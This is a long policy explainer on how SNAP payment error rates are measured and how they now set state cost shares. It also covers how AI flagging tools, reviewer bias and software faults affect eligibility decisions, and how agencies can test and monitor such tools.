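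On July 30, 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked the department for its records on the tool. The request, ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), would serve as a checklist for anyone judging such a purchase. It covers:

- test results that the state required before buying;
- the criteria the tool uses to flag or score a case;
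- known instances of false or made-up output;
- error rates for applicants with limited English or incomplete documents;
- the procedures and training for staff who review flags, and whether those staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output;
- how many reviewed applications ended in approval, denial or a changed benefit.

Seeing the reasoning matters most to the reviewer. A case reader that points to a pay stub dated two weeks after the last one gives the reviewer something to verify, unlike a bare score.

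Nevada paid about $1 million for a SAS product that scores the state's decisions each month by the likelihood and size of an error. SAS reports that caseworkers who followed up on the scores found $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. That figure leaves out underpayments, and SAS does not say how many cases the workers reviewed, so readers cannot calculate the amount found per review. The state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays.

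The $130,000 is small compared with Nevada's goal. Officials hope that this system and their continuous income checks will together cut the error rate by as much as two percentage points. If the $52 million bill the state fears is 5% of its annual benefits, the lowest share a state can owe, Nevada pays out about $87 million a month. The $130,000 is 0.15% of that, and a two-point cut would mean preventing about $1.7 million in payment errors a month. The first two months may have covered only part of the caseload, so later results could be much better. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

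Florida set aside $4 million, but its published error rates cannot yet show whether the effort has reduced errors. WLRN reported in November that the legislature's effort seemed to have had the opposite effect, because the unofficial rate rose from 14.49% for the period through March 2026 to 14.61% for the period through May. Both periods ended before Florida signed its contract with the vendor, Executive Information Solutions, on September 11. The state's monthly reports run about six months behind, so the first one that could reflect the vendor's work will not appear until about March 2027.

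### How a flag affects the reviewer

A flag leads the reviewer to expect an error. It can help if it also identifies the problem, because the reviewer then knows which document to open. But a reviewer who expects an error may mistake something minor for one, such as a misspelled street name on a rent receipt, or may read an ambiguous pay stub in the way that confirms the flag. Knezek told Michigan's legislators that the AI tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", although payment errors are mostly honest mistakes. A reviewer given that description will probably read the file with more suspicion than one told to "check the income".

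In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Without a reason for the score, an official has to search the whole file for something wrong, and many files contain some minor fault. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used data on whether applicants had Dutch nationality, which officials could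 not have known from the score alone.

The model was one of several causes. Strict rules made families repay in full over small mistakes, and some of the worst cases began with investigations of childcare agencies, not with the model's score. The human check should have protected families from a faulty model, but it gave officials no way to find the fault.

The opposite danger is that unflagged cases get no scrutiny. A worker who knows that the software sends risky cases to a supervisor may treat an unflagged case as approved, which is the omission error described earlier. In Kansas, that would have been a mistake in one of every 13 unflagged cases.

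If reviewers read only flagged cases, they won't find the errors the tool misses, and the agency's records will make it look as if the tool misses nothing. Wisconsin can report that 25% of its flagged cases had errors, but that figure doesn't measure errors in the rest. A model that learns from reviewers' findings will make the problem worse, because the new examples it gets are only of errors it already catches.

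### Blind samples of unflagged cases

An agency can correct for both dangers by adding randomly chosen unflagged cases to the review queue without telling reviewers which cases are which.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases and a tool that performs like Kansas's. It flags 594 cases, and reviewers find errors in 136 of them. The agency also draws 200 of the 9,406 unflagged cases at random, and reviewers find errors in 15, or 7.5%. The calculation then runs like this:

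1. Estimate the errors among all unflagged cases: 0.075 × 9,406, or about 705.
2. Add the errors in flagged cases: 705 + 136 = 841.
3. Estimate the tool's sensitivity: 136 ÷ 841, or 16%.

With only 200 cases, the number of missed errors could be from about 400 to 1,100, and the sensitivity from 11% to 25%. These ranges are wide, but they are enough to show that the tool misses most errors. The extra reviews take 200 hours, at an hour each. If the agency cannot spare that time, it can apply the tool's rules to the cases in its official quality control sample, as Thorn and colleagues did, but this does not measure how flags affect reviewers.

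To measure how the flag affects reviewers, the agency can hide it on a random half of the flagged cases. If reviewers report errors in 30% of cases when they see the flag and 23% when they don't, the flag either helped them find real errors or led them to report errors that weren't there. A second reviewer who has not seen any flags can reread the disputed cases to determine which happened.

Blinding is harder when the tool's selection criteria are obvious. Reviewers who know that Kansas's checklist selects only households of three or four people will recognize a single retiree as part of the random sample. It is harder to guess which cases were selected by a model that weighs dozens of characteristics. Where the criteria are obvious, the agency can at least give reviewers the unflagged cases in the same format and with the same time allowance as flagged ones, and avoid labels such as "low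 risk".

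## Measuring errors with random samples

Reviews of flagged cases can fix errors, but they can't show how common errors are, because the agency did not choose those cases at random. Quality control (QC) therefore uses random samples. From October 2027, QC results will determine how much of the SNAP benefit bill each state must pay.

### From the monthly sample to the official rate

Each state draws two samples a month, as the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that runs SNAP, explains. One contains households receiving benefits. The other contains households that the state denied, suspended or cut off, and it produces a separate rate. The payment error rate comes from the first sample, in five steps:

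1. **Selection.** A state picks about 1,000 cases a year, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026).
2. **State review.** A QC reviewer investigates each case again from the beginning. The reviewer interviews the household, contacts outsiders such as employers, and works out what the household should have received in the sample month. The state has 115 days after the month ends to finish.
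3. **Federal review.** USDA reviews some of the same cases a second time.
4. **Adjustment.** USDA uses regression, a statistical method, to correct the state's result for differences between the two reviews. In a simplified case, if the state found a 6% error rate but federal reviewers found 7.5% in the cases they checked, the official rate would end up near 7.5%.
5. **Publication.** USDA announces the rates in June, about nine months after the fiscal year ends.

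Sources differ on how many cases are rechecked in the third step. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* says that the department rechecks about half of the roughly 50,000 cases that states review each year. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, put the share at about one-third, which fits the fiscal year 2023 data better. States reviewed 45,467 cases that year, and the federal subsample ranged from 155 cases in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin. Even if all 53 state and territorial agencies had matched Wisconsin, the total would have been 22,684, just under half. A smaller federal subsample makes the official error rate less certain.

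QC reviewers spend more time on each case than caseworkers do and may see documents that did not exist when the caseworker made the decision. A case can therefore be correct at certification and still count as an error months later. When the state finds an error, it must repay the household for an underpayment or recover an overpayment.

The sample is large enough to estimate a state's error rate but not each office's. An office with 2% of the caseload would have about 20 cases in the sample each year, so an agency that wants office error rates has to add its own random reviews.

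### The tolerance and the formula

The error tolerance for fiscal year 2026 was $58 a month, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (2025). Reviewers report every error, but USDA leaves those of $58 or less out of the error rate unless the household was ineligible, in which case its whole benefit counts.

USDA adjusts the tolerance each year with the Thrifty Food Plan, its estimate of what a basic diet costs. As of August 2026, USDA had not listed a tolerance for fiscal year 2027. The tolerance has never risen by more than $9 in a year since annual adjustments began in 2015, so the new figure is unlikely to change the results below.

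Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, sets out the full formula. In words, it is:

*payment error rate* = (counted overpayments + counted underpayments) ÷ all benefits paid

The family of three from the earlier example should receive $466 a month. Its two possible mistakes fall on opposite sides of the tolerance.

| Mistake | Monthly overpayment | Amount that counts |
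|---|---|---|
| Two-weekly pay multiplied by 2 | $43 | $0 |
| Second job missing | $180 | $180 |
| Both | $223 | $223 |

An error above the $58 threshold counts in full. Small mistakes can add up to an error that counts. If the worker who multiplied by 2 also entered a rent that was $60 too high, the rent mistake alone would add $18 to the benefit, and neither mistake would count by itself. Together they add $61, all of which counts.

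The USDA inspector general's audit *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* recommended that reviewers identify every discrepancy in a case before applying the tolerance. A reviewer who set aside each small mistake on finding it would miss cases where the mistakes together exceed the tolerance.

One odd effect of the formula is that overpayments that don't count as errors lower the error rate. In a sample of ten such families, seven receive the correct $466, two receive $509 because of the pay conversion, and one receives $646 because of the missing job. The state has paid $4,926 in total, and only the $180 overpayment from the missing job counts, so the rate is 3.65%. If the two conversions had been right, the rate would have been slightly higher, at 3.72%, because the state would have paid $86 less in total with the same $180 in counted errors.

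Corinth also shows that an underpayment raises the rate more than an overpayment of the same size, because the underpayment reduces the total paid. In a state with a 10% error rate, a $180 overpayment raises the rate about as much as $162 in errors would if the total paid stayed the same, and a $180 underpayment raises it about as much as $198 would.

Changing the tolerance threshold changes the error rate even if staff work as before. Without a threshold, the rate for the ten families would be 5.4%. FRAC (2025) estimates that raising the threshold from $25 to $50 in 2009 cut the national rate by 15%. According to the Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection*, Congress has considered removing the threshold, which would make some states pay more. Comparisons of rates over time need to account for which threshold applied.

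### The 2025 results and the states' new bill

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in improper payments. The rate, which does not measure fraud, consisted of 9.28 percentage points of overpayments and 1.33 of underpayments, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026).

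The national rate was 0.31 points lower than the year before. The federal payment accuracy page *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives a margin of error of 0.49 points for the 2023 estimate. If the margin is still about that size, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) gives the cost-sharing brackets in the 2025 law and the number of states in each.

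| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States, by 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 13, plus 6 with a delay |

For fiscal year 2028, the first year of cost sharing, a state can use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. After that, its bill depends on its error rate from three years earlier. The cases that states sample between October 2026 and September 2027 will therefore determine their bills for fiscal year 2030. Bergh and Rosenbaum, of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, estimate that states will owe about $9 billion in the first year.

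The delay applies to states with the highest error rates. According to FRAC's *SNAP Cost Shifts Will Increase Hunger*, a state qualifies if its error rate times 1.5 is at least 20%, which means a rate of about 13.33% or higher. A rate that high in 2025 postpones payment until fiscal year 2029, and a rate that high in 2026 postpones it until 2030.

Some states may therefore pay sooner because their error rates fell. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year and may owe around $100 million in fiscal year 2028. Georgia, with a rate of 15.21%, will owe nothing that year.

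Bergh and Rosenbaum want Congress to delay cost sharing for every state by two years. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Boccia and Turman (2026) oppose using the farm bill to delay it, because states with high error rates could keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

### A measured rate of 7.8%

A state's measured error rate is an estimate that varies with the random sample drawn. If a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year has a measured rate of 7.8%, with an illustrative margin of error of two points either side, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.8% to 9.8%. That range spans three cost brackets, in which the state would pay nothing, $100 million or $200 million.

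The law uses only the measured rate, so the state would owe $100 million. If the sample had produced a rate of 8%, the state would owe $200 million. The 0.2-point difference represents just $4 million in payment errors.

The table shows how often each bill would come up if the state's true rate were exactly 7.8% and stayed there.

| Measured rate | Chance | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 4% | $0 |
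| 6% to just under 8% | 54% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 41% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 2% | $300 million |

The average bill would be about $140 million. A state that budgeted $100 million would fall short in roughly two years out of five, even if its staff became no less accurate.

The two-point margin in this example is realistic. Bauer and Schanzenbach found that the average standard error of a state's rate in 2023 was 1.1 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 2.2 points. Alaska's margin was more than seven points. Between 2022 and 2025, 43 states had rates in at least two brackets.

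Bauer and Schanzenbach, who oppose the cost shift, conclude that year-to-year changes mostly reflect luck. This is a fair reading of small changes but not of large ones. With a standard error of 1.1 points in each year, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about three points. New Jersey's fall of 7.5 points is far larger than that. North Carolina's fall from 10.21% to 7.36% is just within that range, so it could be partly or wholly chance. Five states stayed below 6% in all four years, which luck alone does not easily explain.

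Larger samples would make the rate more reliable, but halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that QC reviews cost about $100 million a year, so the extra reviews might cost $300 million a year. That is a lot for a measurement system but only about 3% of what the states are due to pay in the first year.

USDA's older penalties, which remain in force, account for sampling error. A state is liable only if the lower end of its error rate's margin of error exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. Massachusetts had an error rate of 12.49% in 2025. With a two-point margin, the lower end would be 10.49%, below the 11.15% needed to count toward a penalty. Under the new law, the same rate would require the state to pay 15% of its benefit costs, or about $350 million.

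The older penalties are also smaller, and a state can settle by investing half the amount in fixing the causes of its errors. Maryland's penalties for 2022 to 2024 totaled $28 million, according to CBS News' *Maryland wrongly paid SNAP benefits to $2M lottery winner*. Under the new law, the state could owe around $220 million for a single year.

### Wrongful denials and slow decisions

The payment error rate covers only households that received benefits. In the training example where the software converted a family's pay twice, the family was eligible but appeared to earn too much and lost $466 a month. That mistake would add nothing to the payment error rate. If the agency had approved the same family without its second job on record, the $180 overpayment would have counted in full.

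Wrongful refusals appear instead in the case and procedural error rate, which comes from the second QC sample. This rate is the share of denials, suspensions and terminations in which the state made the wrong decision or did not follow the correct procedure. The official national rate for fiscal year 2024 was 43.81%, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) gives 42.40% for 2024 and 38.34% for 2025, based on the states' own findings before federal adjustment. That adjustment raised the 2024 rate by more than a percentage point.

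This rate does not affect any cost share. The table shows both 2025 error rates for several states and the share of benefits each state would pay in fiscal year 2028.

| State | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate (state-reported) | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.47% | 6.19% | 0% |
| Kentucky | 4.70% | 38.27% | 0% |
| Ohio | 6.76% | 50.21% | 5% |
| Texas | 9.34% | 56.94% | 10% |
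| Massachusetts | 12.49% | 15.55% | 15% |
| Georgia | 15.21% | 75.07% | 0% (delayed) |

South Dakota does well on both measures, so a state can pay people accurately without wrongly refusing others. Massachusetts has one of the lowest case and procedural error rates in the country but faces the highest cost share. Ohio's share would be a third as large, although half of its sampled refusals contained an error.

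The case and procedural error rate is a rough measure because it counts a defective notice to an ineligible household the same as a wrongful denial of an eligible one, and it does not show how much money households lost. It can also miss harm, since a denial may count as correct when the state properly asked for a document that an eligible parent could not obtain.

### How asking for more proof can lower the rate

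A state can reduce its payment error rate by finding out more about each household, but the rate can also fall because the households that are hardest to check leave the caseload.

Suppose a state pays benefits to 1,000 households, each entitled to $466 a month. The 600 households with simple incomes receive the right amount. The other 400 have irregular earnings, and half of them are overpaid by $180 because a second job is missing from their case records. The errors total $36,000 of the $502,000 paid, a rate of 7.2%, so the state has to pay 5% of benefits.

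The agency then starts demanding a signed letter from every employer. Of the households with irregular earnings, 150 cannot get one and lose their benefits, though half of them had not been overpaid. The remaining errors total $22,500 of the $418,600 a month still paid in benefits, or 5.4%, so the state no longer has to pay a share of benefit costs. The agency has prevented $13,500 a month in overpayments by taking away $69,900 a month that families were entitled to.

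The rate falls only because the agency has lost error-prone cases. If it had dropped 150 households at random, the rate would have stayed at about 7.2%. Corinth proves that adding a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. A state therefore has a reason to enroll a retiree with a steady pension and to avoid a house cleaner paid in cash. But once a state pays a share of every benefit, it also saves money by enrolling fewer households of any kind.

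It is harder to tell whether states are acting on these incentives. SNAP caseloads fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth found no association between how strong a state's reasons were to cut its error rate under the law's early provisions and how far its caseload fell. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that pressure over error rates drove the decline. But a comparison between states cannot detect a response that all of them shared, and Corinth does not claim that the law had no effect.

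Some states have made benefits harder to get. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona apparently denied applicants who could not document who lived in their home, even when the agency had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said they needed a signed statement from another person that nobody else lived there. Arizona has since reversed the policy. Illinois and Georgia now make most households recertify twice as often, which gives workers more chances to catch changes but eligible families more chances to lose benefits over paperwork.

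The spring 2026 survey by APHSA and the Urban Institute suggests that such tradeoffs are common. Of 38 states, 22 (58%) had made at least one operational tradeoff to concentrate on payment accuracy, including the 15 (40%) that had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time. Twenty were relying less on self-attestation (accepting an applicant's statements without proof) or planned to, and another nine were considering it.

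The 40% figure shows where states put their effort, but the survey did not ask how many more people waited past the deadline or lost benefits, so the resulting harm is unknown. The payment error rate would not show harm from late decisions either, because it does not measure timeliness. An agency should therefore report its processing times, denial rate, and case and procedural error rate alongside its payment error rate.

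### Sampling in Medicaid and unemployment insurance

Medicaid and unemployment insurance also use random samples, but on different schedules. Under Medicaid's Payment Error Rate Measurement program, federal contractors review about a third of the states each year, so each state gets a new error rate every three years. In the two years between federal reviews, the state reviews samples of its own eligibility decisions, including denials and terminations. The three-year cycle gives states more time to act on the results, but a new problem may take years to show up in the federal rate.

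The Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement program requires states to sample paid unemployment insurance claims every week. Investigators contact the claimant and employers to determine what the state should have paid. States also take separate samples of claims denied for insufficient earnings, for the reason the job ended, and for other reasons, such as not being available for work. An agency can then see which kind of denial is most often wrong. SNAP's single case and procedural error rate does not break errors down this way.

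The financial incentives also differ. States already pay part of Medicaid's costs, and state payroll taxes on employers fund most regular unemployment benefits. SNAP is unusual because the states' share of costs will depend directly on a sampled error rate and will jump sharply at fixed thresholds.

### How states have biased their own results

The first QC review is vulnerable to bias because states check their own work. For many years, the federal government also paid bonuses to states with low or improving error rates. In 2017, agencies in Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle Justice Department allegations that they had hired a consultant to help lower their error rates, made changes that biased their QC reviews, and then received bonuses they were not entitled to. Other states, including Texas and Florida, later settled similar allegations.

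The problem was widespread enough that USDA did not publish a national error rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. Some of the apparent long-term increase in the rate probably comes from more honest measurement. FGA's *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that supports cost sharing, says that the national rate has tripled from 3.66% and blames states' weak incentives. But the 3.66% figure predates USDA's tighter checks, and FGA itself accuses state agencies of having falsified error data.

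The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Review Handbook* (2022) now lists practices that bias the results. Many of its rules keep reviewers separate from the people whose work they check:

- Reviewers may not handle a case if they took part in the original decision, discussed it with staff who did, or know the household.
- Local offices must not know in advance which of their cases are in the sample.
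- Nobody may add, remove or alter documents in a sampled case to change the finding.
- Caseworkers may not contact a sampled household to obtain statements that would change the result, and no one may encourage a household to refuse to cooperate.
- A reviewer's performance rating may not depend on the state's error rate or on how many errors the reviewer finds.

The handbook also bars reviewers from setting out to prove a case correct or incorrect, because either aim can bias the sample.

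States can also lower their measured error rate by leaving reviews unfinished. If 100 of 1,000 sampled cases contain errors, the true error rate is 10%. If reviewers abandon 20 of those 100 cases, they will find 80 errors in 980 cases, or 8.2%. They would still have completed 98% of the sample, the minimum a state needs to avoid a corrective action plan for incomplete reviews. Federal staff reduce this effect by estimating errors for incomplete cases.

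The federal re-review is the main protection against bias, but it works better against some kinds than others. A federal reviewer can readily spot a misapplied rule in the file, but will find it much harder to notice a question the state reviewer never asked or a document someone removed.

The temptation to underreport errors has also grown. Virginia and Wisconsin paid about $7 million each, whereas a state that issues $2 billion in benefits could now save $100 million a year by moving down one bracket. FRAC (2026) notes that Congress created QC in 1977 to diagnose problems, not to punish states. States that face a large bill for each error they report have less reason to look hard for them.

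An auditor can test for bias by comparing the state's findings with the federal ones. If the state's mistakes are honest, it should sometimes report errors that federal reviewers reject and sometimes miss errors that they find. If nearly all the differences make the state look better, the auditor should examine how the state supervises its reviewers and why it left cases unfinished.

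## Tracing errors to the worker, the client or the software

An agency can use a random sample to estimate how many payments are wrong, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a caseworker misreads a pay stub, one household gets the wrong amount, and a supervisor can show the worker what to look for. A wrong rule in the eligibility system produces the wrong amount for every household it covers, whoever handles the case, and coaching caseworkers won't fix it.

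In North Carolina, workers entered new rents correctly, but the system added them to the old ones. For the family of three in the earlier example, that meant an overpayment of $90 a month. Overpaying 2,000 households by that amount would cost $180,000 a month. A class on shelter costs would not have prevented the overpayments, because the workers had made no mistake.

### Finding where a case went wrong

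Error reports usually divide causes between the client and the agency, which puts a worker's typing slip and a programming fault in the same category. To separate them, a reviewer can follow the information through the case:

1. Check whether the household gave the agency the correct fact, using the application, interview notes, documents and call records. If it did not, and the worker asked, the error began with the client.
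2. If the agency had the fact, compare it with the entry in the system. A wrong entry points to the worker, unless a bot or a scanning tool made it.
3. If every entry is right, calculate the benefit by hand. A different result points to the software.
4. Replay the case in a test copy of the system, taking the same steps in the same order.

The last step matters because some faults depend on the order of events. In North Carolina, a reviewer who opened a new test case and typed in the current rent would have got the right benefit, because the fault appeared only when someone changed an existing rent.

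The table applies these steps to the family of three, which should receive $466 a month, or $481 after the rent increase.

| What happened | Benefit paid | Cause | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent did not mention the second job when asked | $646 | Client | A clearer question, or a data match |
| The parent mentioned the job, but the worker did not enter it | $646 | Worker | Coaching, or more time to read the notes |
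| The worker converted the pay by hand, and the system converted it again | $0 | Worker and screen design | A label on the income field |
| The rent rose from $900 to $950, and the system counted both | $571 | Software | A programming change |

The first two households receive the same wrong amount, so only the interview notes can show which cause applies. In the third case, the worker made the wrong entry, but other workers will repeat it until the screen shows who is supposed to do the conversion.

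Client errors can have a similar origin. U.S. Digital Response showed state officials a change report form that explained the household's duties in one long, complex paragraph, alongside a version with short sentences and clear spaces to fill in. If hundreds of households leave out the same fact, the agency should check its form before blaming them.

Caseworkers often know about a fault before it appears in a report. U.S. Digital Response's *Where should states focus first?* advises states to read their error data alongside what caseworkers tell them. It helps to ask staff which parts of the system they have learned to work around.

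### Signs of a software fault

An agency can rarely prove from a single case that the software is at fault, but it often can from a group of cases. It needs records of who did what and when. The *SNAP System Integrity Review Tool* (2022), a checklist from the Food and Nutrition Service, covers whether the system keeps an audit trail showing each action, its date, its effective date and the caseworker who took it, and whether managers can sort reports by office and by caseworker.

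| Pattern in the errors | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| One or two workers account for most of them | Those workers misunderstand a rule or a screen |
| Many workers in one office make them | Local training or a supervisor's advice |
| Workers in every office make them | The software, statewide training or the policy manual |
| They affect nearly every household with one feature, such as a recent rent change | The software |
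| They appear in cases that no worker touched that month | An automatic update |
| They begin in the week of a software release | The release |

Suppose an agency has 200 workers with similar caseloads and finds the same error 12 times. If every worker were equally likely to make it, the chance that at least one worker would make it three or more times would be only about 0.5%, so three errors from one person are worth discussing with that worker. The chance that all 12 errors would come from different workers would be about 71%. That pattern could come from a software fault or an unclear page in the policy manual, so the reviewer still has to check whether correct entries produce wrong benefits.

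A rise in errors just after a software release can be due to chance, especially in a small sample. Suppose an error appears in 2% of reviewed cases for months and then in 6% in the month after a release. If the agency reviews 200 cases a month, the count has risen from about four to 12, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 months. The official QC sample has only about 80 active cases a month in a typical state, so the same change would take the count from one or two to five, which would happen by chance about once in 40 months. An agency that tracked 30 equally common errors in the QC sample would see at least one such jump by chance in about half of all months.

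Errors are hardest to trace in October because income limits, deductions and maximum benefits all change on October 1, and an agency may release new software and new training at the same time.

### Test cases with known answers

An agency can find many software faults before they affect households by keeping a fixed set of test cases, calculating the right answer to each, and rerunning the whole set after every change to the system. Programmers call this regression testing, and it matters because correcting one rule can break another.

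The federal checklist is a starting point for a set of test cases. It lists several hundred functions that a SNAP system should have, most of them as yes-or-no questions with the regulation beside them. For example, one item is whether the system converts income to a monthly figure. A state could truthfully answer yes even if the system converts the same pay twice, so the agency has to turn each item into cases with expected results.

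These tests use the family of three, the federal amounts for October 2026 to September 2027 and the standard federal income limit:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $800 every two weeks, $500 a month from a second job, $1,200 in housing costs | $466 | An error in the basic formula |
| The same family, with rent changed from $900 to $950 | $481 | The old rent still counts |
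| The same family, with the main job entered as $1,720 a month | $466 | The system converts monthly pay again |
| The same family, with housing costs of $1,700 | $571 | No cap on the shelter deduction |
| Housing costs of $1,700 and one disabled member | $616 | A cap on a household that is exempt from it |
| Total earnings of $2,960 a month | $200 | An income limit that is too low |
| Total earnings of $2,961 a month | Not eligible | An income limit that is too high |

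Someone outside the software team should work out the expected test answers from the regulations. If the agency copies them from the system's past output, the tests won't catch faults the system already has. The answers also need recalculating every October.

FNS similarly tells states to have their own staff or outside consultants write the test scripts, and to keep the developer's team out of the testing. The scripts should include mistakes that users are likely to make, and the testers should confirm each fix themselves. The state then has to run the new system on real cases in part of the state, usually for at least three months. Deciding cases in the old system while staff copy them into the new one does not meet this requirement, because it does not show how the new system performs in real use or whether old records transfer correctly.

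QC can supply more test cases, because its reviewers establish the correct benefit for each household they review. Once the reviews are final, the agency can remove the names and enter the facts into a test copy of the software. These cases contain combinations of income, expenses and household members that a tester might not think of. The agency must calculate each one under the rules in effect in its sample month.

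Test cases reveal only the faults they cover, and FNS notes that its own checklist omits some policies and many state options. Testing also misses errors that arise when the state has misread a regulation, because the expected answer will be as wrong as the software's.

### Repeated tests, version records and a way to stop AI tools

For a rules engine, running the tests once after each change is enough, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, and its vendor may update the underlying model even when the agency has changed nothing.

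Wisconsin's unemployment agency shows the risk of testing only once. It trained a machine-learning model on past claims and used it from December 2020 to June 2021 to release held payments. The head of the unemployment division later said that the model "made no mistakes", but Ho and colleagues report that its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. State auditors found that the agency had relied on tests from the design stage and had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy. The agency rejected their call for continued testing, which it seems to have understood as a demand to retrain the model.

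The model may still have been as accurate as the staff. The federal measure of poor-quality unemployment decisions was 29 to 33%, but it includes procedural faults such as inadequate explanations, so it is not comparable to the model's error rate. The more serious problem is that the error rate could rise almost fivefold without the agency noticing.

A test set for a chatbot should consist of questions about the agency's own rules. Pennsylvania counts a month as four weeks, so the right benefit for the family of three is $509, but a model that has learned the general federal rule may output $466. The agency should ask each question several times, in different words, every month and whenever the vendor changes the model.

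The agency should also compare software versions question by question. Suppose an old version answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and a new one answers 170. The new version might have got 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the overall scores are not enough to tell which is better. The agency will learn more by reading the 30 answers that changed, particularly if the new mistakes concern common questions.

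For every answer, the agency should record the model version, the instructions it gave the model and the policy documents the model searched. If the agency discovers that a version gave wrong advice for six weeks, these records let it find the cases that workers decided with that version instead of rechecking every case from that period.

The record should also show which actions a bot took. Ho and colleagues report that in one state that used a bot to prepare SNAP cases, some workers thought the bot's notes asking for individual review came from a colleague who was avoiding work.

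Someone needs the authority to switch the tool off, a written threshold for doing so, and a plan for how staff will work without it. Office of Management and Budget guidance recommends that federal agencies require vendors to return to an earlier version if a new one falls short, and states can put the same term in their contracts. Easy questions should have a separate threshold, because the break-even accuracy in the Los Angeles experiment was much higher for them (about 81%).

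### How the IRS scores its help line

Staff and software can each do well when tested separately and still produce wrong answers together. The IRS has measured their combined results on its telephone lines for decades.

IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management*, the manual for its reviewers, sets out five scores:

- customer accuracy, meaning that the caller got the right answer and the right resolution;
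- regulatory accuracy, meaning that the employee followed the law's procedures;
- procedural accuracy, meaning that the employee followed the agency's own procedures;
- professionalism;
- timeliness.

Each score is the share of applicable items that the employee got right. An employee who answers a caller correctly but skips an internal step can lose points for the skipped step without lowering the measure of whether the public got correct answers.

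The recording system chooses calls at random. For 10% of contacts, it also captures the employee's screen, including up to an hour of research after the caller hangs up. Reviewers can see whether the employee looked up the rule, used the software properly or misread a correct result. They record a reason for each defect, and managers must consider failures to use the agency's Interactive Tax Law Assistant software when they appraise staff. The screen recordings address the weakness in the agency's 1989 pilot, in which nobody checked whether employees had used the new software.

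Accuracy has improved since regular testing began, although the questions and methods have changed too much for an exact comparison. Government auditors judged 38% of answers wrong or incomplete in 1987. The error rate had fallen to 9% by 2008, and it was about the same for tax law questions in 2023.

A score still depends on the reviewer. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, checked some 2018 reviews and found that reviewers had misjudged customer accuracy in eight of 111 tax law calls and five of 116 account calls. At that error rate, the agency could not be confident that a difference of a point or two between offices was real.

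A good scoring system does not guarantee improvement either. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) describes an audit of 200 calls to five phone lines in early 2025. The auditors judged that 52 callers did not receive quality service and that 14 of the 200 received inaccurate information. The IRS's own reviews had repeatedly identified some of the same faults between October 2020 and July 2025. Managers assigned training videos and job aids, but no rule required anyone to check whether these worked. IRS officials also blamed high staff turnover.

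A benefits agency could adapt the method by recording both the tool's output and the final decision for a random sample of cases. Suppose it reviews 400:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision right | 320 | 24 |
| Final decision wrong | 20 | 36 |

Caseworkers corrected 24 of the tool's 60 errors but replaced 20 of its correct results with wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 85% for the tool to 86% for the final decisions. Improving the tool could prevent up to 36 of the 56 remaining errors. To address the other 20, the agency needs to train caseworkers on when to trust the tool. To find out whether the tool is worth having, the agency also needs to know how accurate similar staff are without it.

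### MiDAS, Robodebt and the Medicaid renewal fault

In three well-known failures, the software repeated one mistake across thousands of cases, and the agency's records made it look like the fault of the people it harmed.

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, treated any discrepancy in a claim, however minor, as possible fraud and gave the claimant 10 days to respond, according to an advocacy group that States Newsroom cites. It also spread a person's income evenly over a period when it should have looked at individual paychecks. Michigan demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid.

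Caseworkers could do little to prevent this, because the system made most findings without anyone reading the file. Ho and colleagues cite project status reports warning that MiDAS could not read large parts of the old records the state had transferred into it. The warnings did not stop the accusations, and claimants had to challenge them one at a time. Of the findings the state later re-examined, 93% were wrong. At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 at random could have expected to find about 19 errors, so a few days' work before the first demands went out would have exposed the fault.

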